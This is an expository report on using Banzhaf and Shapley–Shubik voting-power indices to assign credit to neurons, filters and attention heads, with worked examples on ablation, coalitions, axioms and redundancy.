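# Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik voting-power indices as measures of credit for neurons and attention heads

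## Treating a neural network as a voting body

A voting-power index measures how often one voter's vote decides the outcome. Political scientists use such indices because a member's number of votes can be a poor guide to their influence. If one shareholder owns 51 of a company's 100 shares and decisions need a simple majority, the holders of the other 49 never affect a result. The two standard measures are the Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, and the Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index is named after John Banzhaf, a lawyer who proposed it in 1965, nearly twenty years after Lionel Penrose had worked out the same measure.

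Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also want to know how much credit each part deserves. A network produces an answer through the joint work of hundreds or thousands of small parts, and researchers can switch parts off and check whether the answer is still right. If each part counts as a voter and the network's output as the result of the vote, political scientists' voting-power formulas apply almost unchanged, and several methods for crediting neurons, filters and attention heads use them. The scores can mislead, however, because an index may single out a few parts in a network where many share the work.

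### Components and logits

A neuron, the smallest working part of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a number fixed in training, adds the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Networks that classify images mostly use convolutional filters, each of which applies one small grid of trained numbers at every position of the image to produce a map of where some pattern occurs. Language models use the transformer, a design that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its characteristic part is the attention head, which gathers information from earlier tokens and adds it at the position of the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and a block of ordinary neurons called the MLP. This report uses "component" to mean any neuron, filter or head that a researcher can switch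 off separately.

Transformers suit the voting picture well because their components mostly add. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position to which every head and every MLP block adds its output. At the end of the network the stream is the sum of the token's starting values and everything the layers have added since. A final linear step turns it into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the model's most likely continuation. A linear step applied to a sum gives another sum, so the logit of any one token splits into a starting term and an amount from each component:

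logit ≈ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The sum is only approximate because layer normalisation rescales the stream just before the final step, by a factor that depends on everything in the stream. The sum is exact if this factor is held at its value from the intact run. Otherwise, switching off some components changes the factor and, with it, every remaining term.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input drawn at random. A head's output is an average plus a part that varies from input to input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation, so the two test different notions of importance.

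*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a task in GPT-2 small that shows the difference between averaging a head's output and zeroing it. A sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to"; the correct next word is "Mary". Some heads pass on both the fact that a name comes next and which name it is. Replacing a head's output with its average over sentences with other names keeps the first and removes the second. Zeroing the output removes both, along with any constant amount that later layers depend on. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and used averages instead.

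Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguished deletion, the loss of the component's information about the input, from spoofing, the harm caused by the replacement value itself. A replacement value can, for instance, make later layers process the sentence as if it were a different one, or give them a combination of values that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant that hurt the model least. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median component, the loss with that constant was only 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The rest is spoofing, since the best constant also carries no information about the input. A zero-ablation score for a typical head in that experiment therefore reflects the harm done by an unusual value more than the head's contribution.

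### Coalitions and value functions

A coalition is a set of components that the researcher leaves intact while ablating all the others. A network with n components has 2ⁿ coalitions, including the full set and the empty one. The value function v gives each coalition S a score v(S). *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) treats the filters of an image classifier as the players. It fixes every filter outside S at its mean output, keeps the trained parameters unchanged, and uses the resulting network's accuracy as v(S). The same procedure works with other scores, such as the loss or the gap in error rates between two groups of people.

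Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, note that a cooperative game consists only of a set of players and a value function. Any index can be computed from these two. A network therefore has no single game. A researcher who changes the list of components, the form of ablation or the score defines a new game, and a component that was powerful in the old game may have no power in the new one.

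Researchers can choose which components count as voters. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used 2,306 filters in one image classifier and 82,944 rows of weight matrices in another, and note that a transformer could equally be divided into attention blocks, heads or individual parameters. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) defines a game within a single head, whose three players are the channels that determine where the head attends and what it copies. The choice can greatly change the results, as Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, although they ranked components by a gradient-based estimate, not a power index. They divided five language models in two ways, into heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and into single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208), and selected the top tenth of components for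 each example of a task. Components that recurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's selection with heads and blocks, but 3.9% with neurons. The tasks also looked alike under the coarser division, because ablating the heads and blocks selected for one task hurt the others about as much, while the selected neurons mattered mainly for their own task.

The form of ablation matters more in some studies than in others. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean instead of zero ablation. Li and Janson found that the form of ablation changed the ranking of components. The ranking under a carefully matched replacement had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking under zero ablation and 0.83 with the ranking under mean ablation.

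Treating a network as a voting body also requires choosing a score. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, by an average of 3.56 in logits, but gave the right name a probability of only 49%. A head that widens an already safe lead raises the logit difference but barely changes the share of correct rankings. Shah and colleagues used the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The margin is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, so keeping only its sign turns a graded score into a vote.

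### Voting games

A voting game is a value function with two scores, win (1) and lose (0), in which adding a member never turns a win into a loss (monotonicity). In a weighted voting game, each voter has a weight, and a coalition wins when its total weight reaches a quota. Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald (2024), in *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games*, give the example of the United States Electoral College, where the states are the voters, their electoral votes are the weights and the quota is 270.

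Now take a very small network with four heads. Heads A, B, C and D add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the score of the right answer, an ablated head adds nothing, and the right answer wins when the kept heads reach 6. Of the 16 coalitions, seven win:

| Heads kept | Total |
|---|---|
| A, B | 7 |
| A, C | 6 |
| A, B, C | 9 |
| A, B, D | 8 |
| A, C, D | 7 |
| B, C, D | 6 |
| A, B, C, D | 10 |

Heads B and C total 5, which is below the quota. Adding D raises the total to 6 and meets the quota, so D has a swing, meaning that adding it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If the heads are added one at a time in the order B, C, D, A, the total is 3 after B, 5 after C and 6 after D. D is the pivotal component of that order because the total first reaches the quota when D is added.

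A veto component is one that every winning coalition needs, like a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council. A dummy has no swing in any coalition. The four-head game contains neither, but changing the quota to 9 produces both. The only winning coalitions are then {A, B, C} and the full set, so heads A, B and C each hold a veto, and D is a dummy even though it still adds 1. Banzhaf's account of the county board of Nassau County, New York, gives a real example of dummies. Six members cast 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure, while the three smallest were dummies because their combined votes could not bring any single large member's total to 16.

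Weights are a poor measure of power even among members who do matter. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The topology of simple games*, point out that three voters with weights 4, 3 and 2 and a quota of 5 have the same winning coalitions as three voters with one vote each and a quota of 2. Heads B and C are similarly interchangeable in the four-head game, because adding B to any combination of the other two heads produces a win exactly when adding C would.

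### Why removing one head at a time is not enough

The most obvious test of a component is its leave-one-out effect, the change in the score when a researcher ablates that component and keeps all the others. For the four heads at the original quota of 6, the total is 6 without A, 7 without B, 8 without C and 9 without D. Each total meets the quota, so the model still gives the right answer and all four leave-one-out effects are zero. A researcher who used only this test would have to report that no head plays any part in the answer, even though the model no longer gives the right answer when all four are ablated.

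In any voting game that the full set wins, removing a single component changes the outcome only if that component has a veto. If the full set loses without a component, then by monotonicity every smaller set without it also loses. Leave-one-out tests on a win-or-lose score therefore detect only components with a veto. Measuring the change in the total instead of the outcome would give effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, but only because the contributions in this example are fixed and additive.

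Philosophers of causation call such a case overdetermination, where an effect has several distinct causes, each sufficient by itself. Here A with B is enough, A with C is enough, and so are B, C and D together. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that overdetermination is rare among everyday events but very common in neural networks, where thousands of neurons act at once and some have similar effects. It also argues that tests of single components will systematically miss it, and suggests searching over sets of components instead. A power index does this by measuring what a component changes across all the coalitions it could join. Both standard indices credit A most, B and C equally, and D least but above zero.

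### Where the voting picture fails

Voters' weights are fixed before a vote, but a head's weight in a transformer can depend on other heads, because earlier heads feed later ones. Wang and colleagues found a group of heads in GPT-2 small that mainly steer later heads' attention away from the name repeated in the prompt. The later heads copy whichever name they attend to, so their contribution to the right answer depends on the earlier group. Other heads start copying only after the usual ones are ablated, a form of self-repair.

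Dependence between layers also makes it less clear what "removing a head" means. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) distinguishes a full ablation, after which later layers recompute everything, from one that forces every head to keep its attention pattern from the intact run. Under the second method, a head that matters only because it affects the attention patterns of later heads appears to have no effect.

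Some voting games cannot be represented by weights and a quota. Suppose heads 1 and 3 are early heads that supply later heads 2 and 4 respectively, and either pair produces the answer alone. Valentiner and Volić show that no weights fit a game of this shape. Heads 1 and 2 win together, as do heads 3 and 4, so the four weights must sum to at least twice the quota. But heads 1 and 3 lose together, as do heads 2 and 4, so the same weights must sum to less than twice the quota. One can still calculate a power index, which needs only the list of winning coalitions, but one cannot determine a head's power from a list of contributions to the logits.

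The loss of monotonicity is more serious. Wang and colleagues found two heads that consistently push against the right name, perhaps because this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. A fifth head that added −2 in the small example would do the same, because A and C win with 6 but would lose with 4 once it joined. In larger models, removing such heads can raise accuracy on a whole task. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for sets of at most three heads whose removal would help, choosing the heads on one set of examples and testing on another. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of three language models and four tasks. Most gains were a few percentage points, but SmolLM3's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. They also proved, for a simplified attention model, that ordinary training on two tasks that need opposite treatment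 of the same feature can put that feature into one head. Removing that head then helps one task and harms the other.

Both indices can still be computed as averages when components can do harm, but the averages are harder to interpret. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help when both are present or both absent and do harm when only one is present. If the good cases score 1 and the bad cases 0, adding either neuron lowers the score by 1 when the other is absent and raises it by 1 when the other is present, so its average effect is 0. Each neuron therefore gets the same value as a dummy, even though adding it always changes the result.

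## The two indices and how they are calculated

Both indices average the difference a voter makes to the outcome, the Banzhaf index over coalitions and the Shapley–Shubik index over the orders in which voters might join. Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, arrived at the Banzhaf measure in 1946 while considering how nations should vote in a world assembly. He measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random (Felsenthal and Machover, *Voting Power Measurement*, 2004). Most later researchers overlooked his work until the late 1990s.

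In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Shapley and Shubik applied to committees a formula that Shapley had published a year earlier for cooperative games in general. Their explanation, quoted in *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988), starts with members who are all willing to vote for a bill. They vote one at a time in random order, and the member whose vote completes the majority gets the credit for passing it.

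In 1965, Banzhaf counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the result, and compared legislators by the ratio of their counts. The sociologist James Coleman proposed closely related measures in 1971, apparently without having seen Banzhaf's paper. Like Penrose and Banzhaf, Coleman wanted to measure influence over a decision, whereas game theorists usually interpret the Shapley value as a player's expected share of a prize.

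### Counting swings

For component i in a network of n components, the Banzhaf index is

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S of the other components, including the empty one. The bracket is the gain from switching i on when exactly the members of S are working. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions, so βᵢ is the average gain. In a voting game, the gain is 1 for a swing and 0 otherwise, so βᵢ is the share of coalitions in which i has a swing. Napel (2017) notes in *Voting Power* that this is also the probability that i decides the outcome if all coalitions are equally likely. The same formula works for accuracy, a logit margin or any other score, in which case game theorists call βᵢ the Banzhaf value.

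In the four-head example, heads A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the quota is 6. The three other heads form eight coalitions for each head to join:

| Head | Losing coalitions that win once the head joins | Swings | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {B}, {C}, {B, C}, {B, D}, {C, D} | 5 | 5/8 |
| B | {A}, {A, D}, {C, D} | 3 | 3/8 |
| C | {A}, {A, D}, {B, D} | 3 | 3/8 |
| D | {B, C} | 1 | 1/8 |

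Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, give an equivalent count that is quicker by hand, which is the number of winning coalitions that include the component minus the number that do not. Head A is in six of the seven winning coalitions, so its count is 6 − 1 = 5. Dividing by 8 gives the difference A makes to how often the answer is right when a coin toss decides whether each of the other heads is on or off. The answer is right 6/8 of the time with A working and 1/8 of the time without it.

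Penrose's version is equivalent, since a voter's chance of being on the winning side equals ½ + βᵢ/2. A head is on the winning side if it works and the answer is right, or if it does not work and the answer is wrong. Head A is on the winning side in 13 of the 16 coalitions (six wins with A and seven losses without it), and 13/16 = ½ + 5/16. A dummy would be on the winning side in half of them.

Coleman used the same swings to define two other indices. His power to prevent action is the number of swings divided by the number of winning coalitions, which is 5/7 for head A. This is the chance that a randomly ablated network depends on A, given that it still answers correctly. His power to initiate action divides the swings by the number of losing coalitions instead, which gives 5/9. This is the chance that restoring A would correct the answer, given that the ablated network gets it wrong. Felsenthal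 and Machover point out that the Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 5/8 for head A.

### Counting orders

The Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all n! orders in which a component is pivotal. To write it as a sum over coalitions, take a coalition S with s members and count the orders in which exactly those members come before i. They can arrive in s! orders, and the remaining components can follow i in (n − s − 1)! orders. Therefore

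φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

For a general value function, this is the Shapley value. The gains are the same as in the Banzhaf formula, but they no longer count equally. The Shapley weights amount to choosing a coalition size from 0 to n − 1 with equal probability and then choosing a coalition of that size at random. Very small and very large coalitions are few, so each of them counts heavily. With four heads the weights are:

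| Other heads already working | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such coalitions | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Shapley weight of each | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf weight of each | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Every swing in the example occurs with one or two other heads working, so each swing accounts for 2 of the 24 orders. Head A is pivotal in 10 orders, B and C in 6 each, and D in 2. These add up to 24 because every order has exactly one pivotal head. The Shapley–Shubik indices are therefore 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12.

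Dividing each head's swings by the total of 12 gives normalised Banzhaf indices of 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12, the same as the Shapley–Shubik indices. The two agree only because the game is so small that all its swings happen to have the same Shapley weight.

Napel gives a five-member game in which the two indices differ. The members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and the quota is 51. They have 11, 5, 3, 3 and 3 swings, so the normalised Banzhaf index gives the largest member 44%, the second 20% and each small member 12%. The Shapley–Shubik index gives them 45%, 20% and 11.7%. With five members, a swing has a Shapley weight of 1/30 if two others are already in the coalition and 1/20 if one or three are. Five of the largest member's 11 swings have the higher weight, compared with one of each small member's three. The second member's share is the same under both indices because two of its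 five swings have the higher weight, the same proportion as among all 25 swings in the game.

### Larger games

An exact index for one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would need about 10⁴³ coalitions of the other heads, with two runs of the model for each. Political scientists can often avoid such a list because they know the weights and the quota. One method multiplies out a polynomial with one factor for each voter. For the heads other than A, with weights 3, 2 and 1, the product is

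(1 + x³)(1 + x²)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x² + 2x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶

The coefficient of each power of x is the number of coalitions with that total weight. Head A has a weight of 4 and the quota is 6, so A has a swing whenever the other heads in a coalition total between 2 and 5. Adding the coefficients of x² through x⁵ gives 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5 swings.

Matsui and Matsui report figures for the Electoral College, with its 51 voters, that a related method produced in a few minutes on an ordinary workstation of the late 1990s. They also prove that even deciding whether the smallest voter is a dummy is NP-complete, so a fast method for every weighted game is unlikely to exist. The indices are harder still to calculate for a network, because researchers must run the model with each coalition of heads to find out whether it wins. They therefore estimate the indices from random samples.

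In the Electoral College figures, the largest state had 54 of the 538 votes, a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.108 and an absolute Banzhaf index of 0.466. A state with three votes had indices of 0.0054 and 0.0229. The Shapley–Shubik indices of the 51 voters add up to 1, but their absolute Banzhaf indices add up to about 4.2. The largest state's Banzhaf index of 0.466 means that it has a swing in nearly half of all coalitions of the other voters, not that it holds nearly half of the power.

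### Absolute and normalised Banzhaf

The absolute Banzhaf index is βᵢ as defined above. The normalised index divides each βᵢ by the sum of all the βᵢ, so the results add up to 1. For the largest state this gives 0.111, close to its Shapley–Shubik index. Felsenthal and Machover trace the normalised form to Banzhaf's followers, since Banzhaf mainly compared pairs of voters, and the ratio of two voters' indices is the same in either form.

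Normalising can reverse the direction of a change. Felsenthal and Machover show this with two four-member committees, which could equally be two versions of a four-head network. In the original version, the answer is right only if heads 1, 2 and 3 all work, and head 4 is a dummy. Head 1 has a swing in 2 of 8 coalitions, so its absolute index is 1/4 and its normalised index is 1/3. After retraining, any three of the four heads are enough. Head 1 now has a swing in 3 of 8 coalitions, so its absolute index rises to 3/8, but its normalised index falls to 1/4 because head 4 now has swings too. A researcher who looked only at normalised scores would conclude that head 1 had become less important, even though its output now decides the answer more often.

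Napel adds that dividing by the sum means the index can no longer be interpreted as a probability. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, compares taking the sum to "adding apples and oranges", since it combines probabilities from different players' viewpoints. Normalised scores are convenient for comparing components within one game, but comparing networks or tasks requires the absolute values.

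### The axioms

Game theorists also compare the measures by the conditions, or axioms, that each one satisfies. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, state four of these for the parts of a language model:

- Dummy: a component that never changes the score gets 0.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every coalition of the others get the same credit.
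- Additivity: if one score is the sum of two others, a component's credit for it is the sum of its credits for those two.
- Efficiency: the credits add up to the difference between the intact network's score and the fully ablated network's score.

The absolute Banzhaf value satisfies the dummy, symmetry and additivity axioms, because it averages a component's gains with weights that are the same for every component and every game. It does not satisfy efficiency, which requires the indices to add up to the total rise in the score. The four heads' indices add up to 12/8 = 1.5, although the score rises only from 0 to 1. When heads 1, 2 and 3 were all necessary, the indices added up to only 3/4.

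The Shapley value is the only measure that satisfies dummy, symmetry, additivity and efficiency. The Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out effect also satisfy the first three, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky are mistaken when they describe the Shapley value as the only measure that does.

A classifier's accuracy on 1,000 images is the average of 1,000 voting games, one for each image. Because the Shapley value and the absolute Banzhaf value are additive, a filter's value for accuracy under either index is the average of its values on the individual images. Normalised Banzhaf scores do not average in this way, because each image has its own divisor.

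The additivity axiom can't be applied directly to voting games, because a coalition that wins two games scores 2 in their sum, so the sum is not a voting game. Shapley and Shubik had claimed that any index other than theirs would lead to logical inconsistency, but Felsenthal and Machover point out that the proof behind this claim depends on such sums. In 1975, Pradeep Dubey gave a valid proof that replaced additivity with the transfer axiom. This axiom combines two voting games into a strict game, in which a coalition wins if it wins both, and a lenient game, in which it wins if it wins either. The sum of a voter's power in the strict and lenient games must equal the sum of its power in the two original games.

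Napel explains that the symmetry, dummy and transfer axioms, together with a requirement that the indices add up to 1, lead to the Shapley–Shubik index. If the indices must instead add up to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the axioms lead to the absolute Banzhaf index, as Dubey and Shapley proved in 1979. *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (2001) derived both indices from more transparent axioms, again with only one that differs. The formal disagreement is thus about what the total should be. A fixed total is natural for dividing up a prize, but there is no obvious reason why the influence of several heads on one answer should add up to 1.

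### One curve for each component

A different route leads to the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out effect from a single function. Suppose that a researcher ablates components at random and keeps component i with probability pᵢ, independently of the rest. The expected score is

F(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ v(S) · (product of pᵢ for i in S) · (product of 1 − pⱼ for j not in S)

with the sum over all coalitions. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced this function, the multilinear extension, whose name reflects that it is linear in each probability separately. With the other probabilities fixed, F equals pᵢ times the expected score with i working plus (1 − pᵢ) times the expected score with i ablated. Its derivative with respect to pᵢ is therefore the difference between those two expected scores. In a voting game, as Freixas and Pons show in *Using the multilinear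 extension to study some probabilistic power indices*, this derivative is the probability that i has a swing.

Now let every component have the same keep probability p. Write f(p) for the expected score and fᵢ(p) for the expected gain from adding component i. A coalition of s others then occurs with probability pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ, so

fᵢ(p) = Σ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

At p = ½, every coalition has weight 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so fᵢ(½) is the Banzhaf value (Owen, 1975, *Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value*). At p = 1, the coalition always contains all the other components, so fᵢ(1) is the leave-one-out effect.

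The Shapley value is the average of fᵢ(p) over all p from 0 to 1, because the integral of pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ over that range is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. The same result follows if each component arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. If i arrives at time p, each of the others is already there with probability p, so i's expected gain is fᵢ(p). Averaging over i's arrival time gives the Shapley value.

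Head A has two swings with one other head working and three with two others working. Its curve is therefore

f_A(p) = 2p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p) = 2p − p² − p³

The integral from 0 to 1 is 1 − 1/3 − 1/4 = 5/12. At p = ½ the value is 1 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 5/8, and at p = 1 it is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The other heads work out in the same way:

| Head | fᵢ(p) | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
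| A | 2p − p² − p³ | 5/12 | 5/8 | 0 |
| B | p − p³ | 3/12 | 3/8 | 0 |
| C | p − p³ | 3/12 | 3/8 | 0 |
| D | p² − p³ | 1/12 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Total | 4p − 4p³ | 1 | 3/2 | 0 |

The totals follow from a general rule. Raising every keep probability by the same small amount changes the expected score by the sum of the separate effects, which is the chain rule of calculus:

f′(p) = f₁(p) + f₂(p) + … + fₙ(p)

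The components' expected gains add up to the slope of f at p. In the example, two winning coalitions have two heads, four have three and one has all four. So f(p) = 2p²(1 − p)² + 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 2p² − p⁴, and the slope is 4p − 4p³, as in the table.

The network's removal curve plots f against the share of components ablated, 1 − p. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the curve's endpoints, f(1) − f(0), as the efficiency axiom requires. The Banzhaf values add up to the slope of f with respect to p where half of the components are missing, and the leave-one-out effects add up to that slope at the intact network. Normalised Banzhaf scores are each component's gain at the halfway point divided by the slope of f there, however steep or flat it is.

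In *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1979), Dubey, Neyman and Weber proved that many other measures are possible. They kept Shapley's linearity and symmetry conditions. They also required that no component get negative credit in a game where adding components never lowers the value, and that a component that always adds the same amount get that amount as credit when every other component does too. Every measure that meets these conditions is a weighted average of fᵢ(p) over p from 0 to 1, and every choice of weights gives a measure that meets them. Weber showed that only uniform weights, which give the Shapley value, make the voters' credits add up to 1 in every voting game.

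Averaging the curve can discard most of its information. The two neurons described earlier help when both are present or both are absent, and do harm when only one is present. Each has the curve 2p − 1, which rises from −1 to 1, so its average and its midpoint are both 0, while the leave-one-out effect is 1.

The choice of index can also change a ranking. Napel notes that the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices always rank voters in the same order when a game has weights and a quota. They can order two voters differently only if replacing either voter with the other would turn some winning coalition into a losing one. One of Napel's examples translates into a network of eight heads in two stages. The early stage works if at least two of its four equal heads work. The late stage has one head of weight 2 and three of weight 1, and needs working heads with a total weight of at least 3. The network's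 answer is right only if both stages work.

An early head then has a Banzhaf index of 12/64, above the 11/64 of a weight-1 late head. The Shapley–Shubik index reverses the order, with 0.093 for the early head and 0.105 for the late one. The early head matters more than the late one when many heads are missing, but less when most are working. The two curves cross at a keep probability of about 0.57.

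### Independent voters or a common probability

Political scientists cannot set a voter's probability of saying yes, so they have justified the two indices by assumptions about how voters behave. The best-known are the mathematician Philip Straffin's, which Braham and Steffen (2002) state formally in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*. Under independence, each voter's probability of saying yes is drawn separately and uniformly between 0 and 1. Under homogeneity, all voters share one probability, which is drawn anew for each proposal.

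Homogeneity leads to the Shapley–Shubik index, because a voter's chance of a swing is then fᵢ(p) averaged over a uniform p. Independence leads to the Banzhaf index, because the chance of a swing is linear in each of the other voters' probabilities, so with independent draws only their means matter, and each mean is ½. *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* (Leech, 1989) shows that any independent distributions with a mean of ½ give the Banzhaf index, even if they are not uniform. The Shapley–Shubik index needs the stronger condition of one common uniform draw. Felsenthal and Machover object that homogeneity makes voters act like clones, and so is not neutral about how they behave.

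That objection matters little in an ablation experiment, because the researcher decides which heads to switch off and how often. Tossing a fair coin for every head samples the coalitions that the Banzhaf index counts. Drawing one p uniformly between 0 and 1 for each run, and keeping every head with that probability, gives the mixture behind the Shapley value. For a head in GPT-2 small, fair coins leave between 54 and 89 of the other 143 heads on in more than 99% of runs, while a shared uniform p makes every number from 0 to 143 equally likely. Banzhaf scores for a large network therefore measure what components do when about half of the network is switched off.

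### When the score is a plain sum

None of these choices matters if the components' contributions add. Suppose the score of a coalition is a constant plus a fixed amount cᵢ for each member i. Adding i then always raises the score by cᵢ, whichever other components are working. The expected score f(p) is a straight line whose slope is the sum of the cᵢ. Since fᵢ(p) equals cᵢ for every p, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out effect are all cᵢ. Dubey and colleagues made this agreement one of their axioms.

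In the four-head example, every measure therefore equals a head's weight if the score is the total. The measures differ when the score is the vote, and only because of the quota.

In a transformer the measures can differ even without a quota, because later heads depend on earlier ones.

The measures can agree even when a score is not a plain sum, because interactions can cancel. Suppose four components are arranged in a ring and contribute nothing alone. Pairs 1–2 and 3–4 each add 1 to the score when both members work, and pairs 2–3 and 4–1 each subtract 1. Every component has one helpful and one harmful neighbour, so its expected gain is 0 at every keep probability. All three measures therefore give every component 0, even though the score is 1 when only components 1 and 2 work and −1 when only components 2 and 3 work.

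## How each index credits many equal, weak components

The two indices differ sharply when many identical components share a task. Suppose a network has n such components and gives the right answer whenever at least k of them work. If k is 1, any one component is enough and the others are backups, while if k is n, every component is needed. Both indices give identical components equal credit, so they can differ only in how much each component gets.

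A component has a swing only when exactly k − 1 of the others are working. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(n − 1, k − 1) such coalitions, so

βᵢ = C(n − 1, k − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

For the Shapley–Shubik index, the pivotal component in any order is the one that arrives in position k. Each component has that position in 1/n of the orders, so φᵢ = 1/n for every k. With twelve components, the values are:

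| Components needed (k) | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | Sum of the 12 Banzhaf indices | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.0054 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 0.226 | 2.71 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.083 | 0.0054 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 1 |

The curve of expected gains explains the pattern. For these games it is

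fᵢ(p) = C(n − 1, k − 1) · pᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This curve peaks at a keep probability of p = (k − 1)/(n − 1). Raising k moves the peak to the right but leaves the area under the curve, which is the Shapley–Shubik index, at 1/n. The Banzhaf index is the height of the curve at p = ½, which is large only when the network needs about half of its components.

### What this means for backups

The Shapley–Shubik index divides a fixed total of 1 among the components, so when they are all equal, each one's share depends only on how many there are. Each of twelve equal components gets about 0.083, whether eleven of them are spare or none are.

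The absolute Banzhaf index does reflect redundancy, since it changes by a factor of 462 between k = 1 and k = 6, but it shrinks towards zero when one copy is enough. At k = 1, a component has a swing only if all eleven others are off, which happens in one coalition out of 2,048. A researcher who tried 1,000 random coalitions would probably never see a given component change the answer, and might conclude that it does nothing, although it can produce the answer by itself.

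A low Banzhaf index is also ambiguous, because the formula gives the same value for k and for n + 1 − k. A component with eleven perfect backups (k = 1) therefore scores the same as one of twelve indispensable components (k = 12). The leave-one-out effect distinguishes these two cases, because it is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. But it is 0 for both k = 1 and k = 11, even though the network can lose eleven components in one case and only one in the other.

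Normalising the Banzhaf indices removes any information they give about redundancy. Twelve equal numbers that add up to 1 must each be 1/12, so the normalised index is 0.083 in every row of the table. The same is true of any other index that gives identical components equal values and has a total of 1.

Backup components in real models are rarely identical, but overlap is common enough for these cases to matter. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured coalitions of ten GPT-2 small heads under mean ablation and found mainly redundancy among heads with the same role.

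### The square-root law

Penrose's best-known result concerns the case where k is a bare majority. Let n = 2m + 1 and k = m + 1. A component then has a swing when the other 2m split evenly, so

βᵢ = (2m)! / (m! · m! · 2²ᵐ)

Stirling's formula approximates m! by √(2πm) · (m/e)ᵐ. Substituting it for each factorial cancels the powers of m, e and 2, which leaves

βᵢ ≈ √(4πm) / (2πm) = 1/√(πm) ≈ √(2/(πn))

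For 101 components, the last expression gives a Banzhaf index of 0.0794, close to the exact value of 0.0796. The 101 Banzhaf indices therefore add up to about 8, and for n components the sum grows like √(2n/π). Each component's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Quadrupling the number of components halves each one's Banzhaf index but quarters its Shapley–Shubik index.

Penrose applied this result to his world assembly. If citizens vote independently and a delegate follows the national majority, a citizen's chance of deciding the national vote falls with the square root of the country's population. To give all citizens equal influence, the delegates' Banzhaf indices must be proportional to the square roots of their countries' populations. A country with four times as many people should have twice the power. Napel notes that this rule depends on citizens voting independently and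 being equally likely to vote either way. In a model where citizens choose from a range of policies and compatriots tend to agree, equal influence instead requires Shapley–Shubik indices roughly proportional to population.

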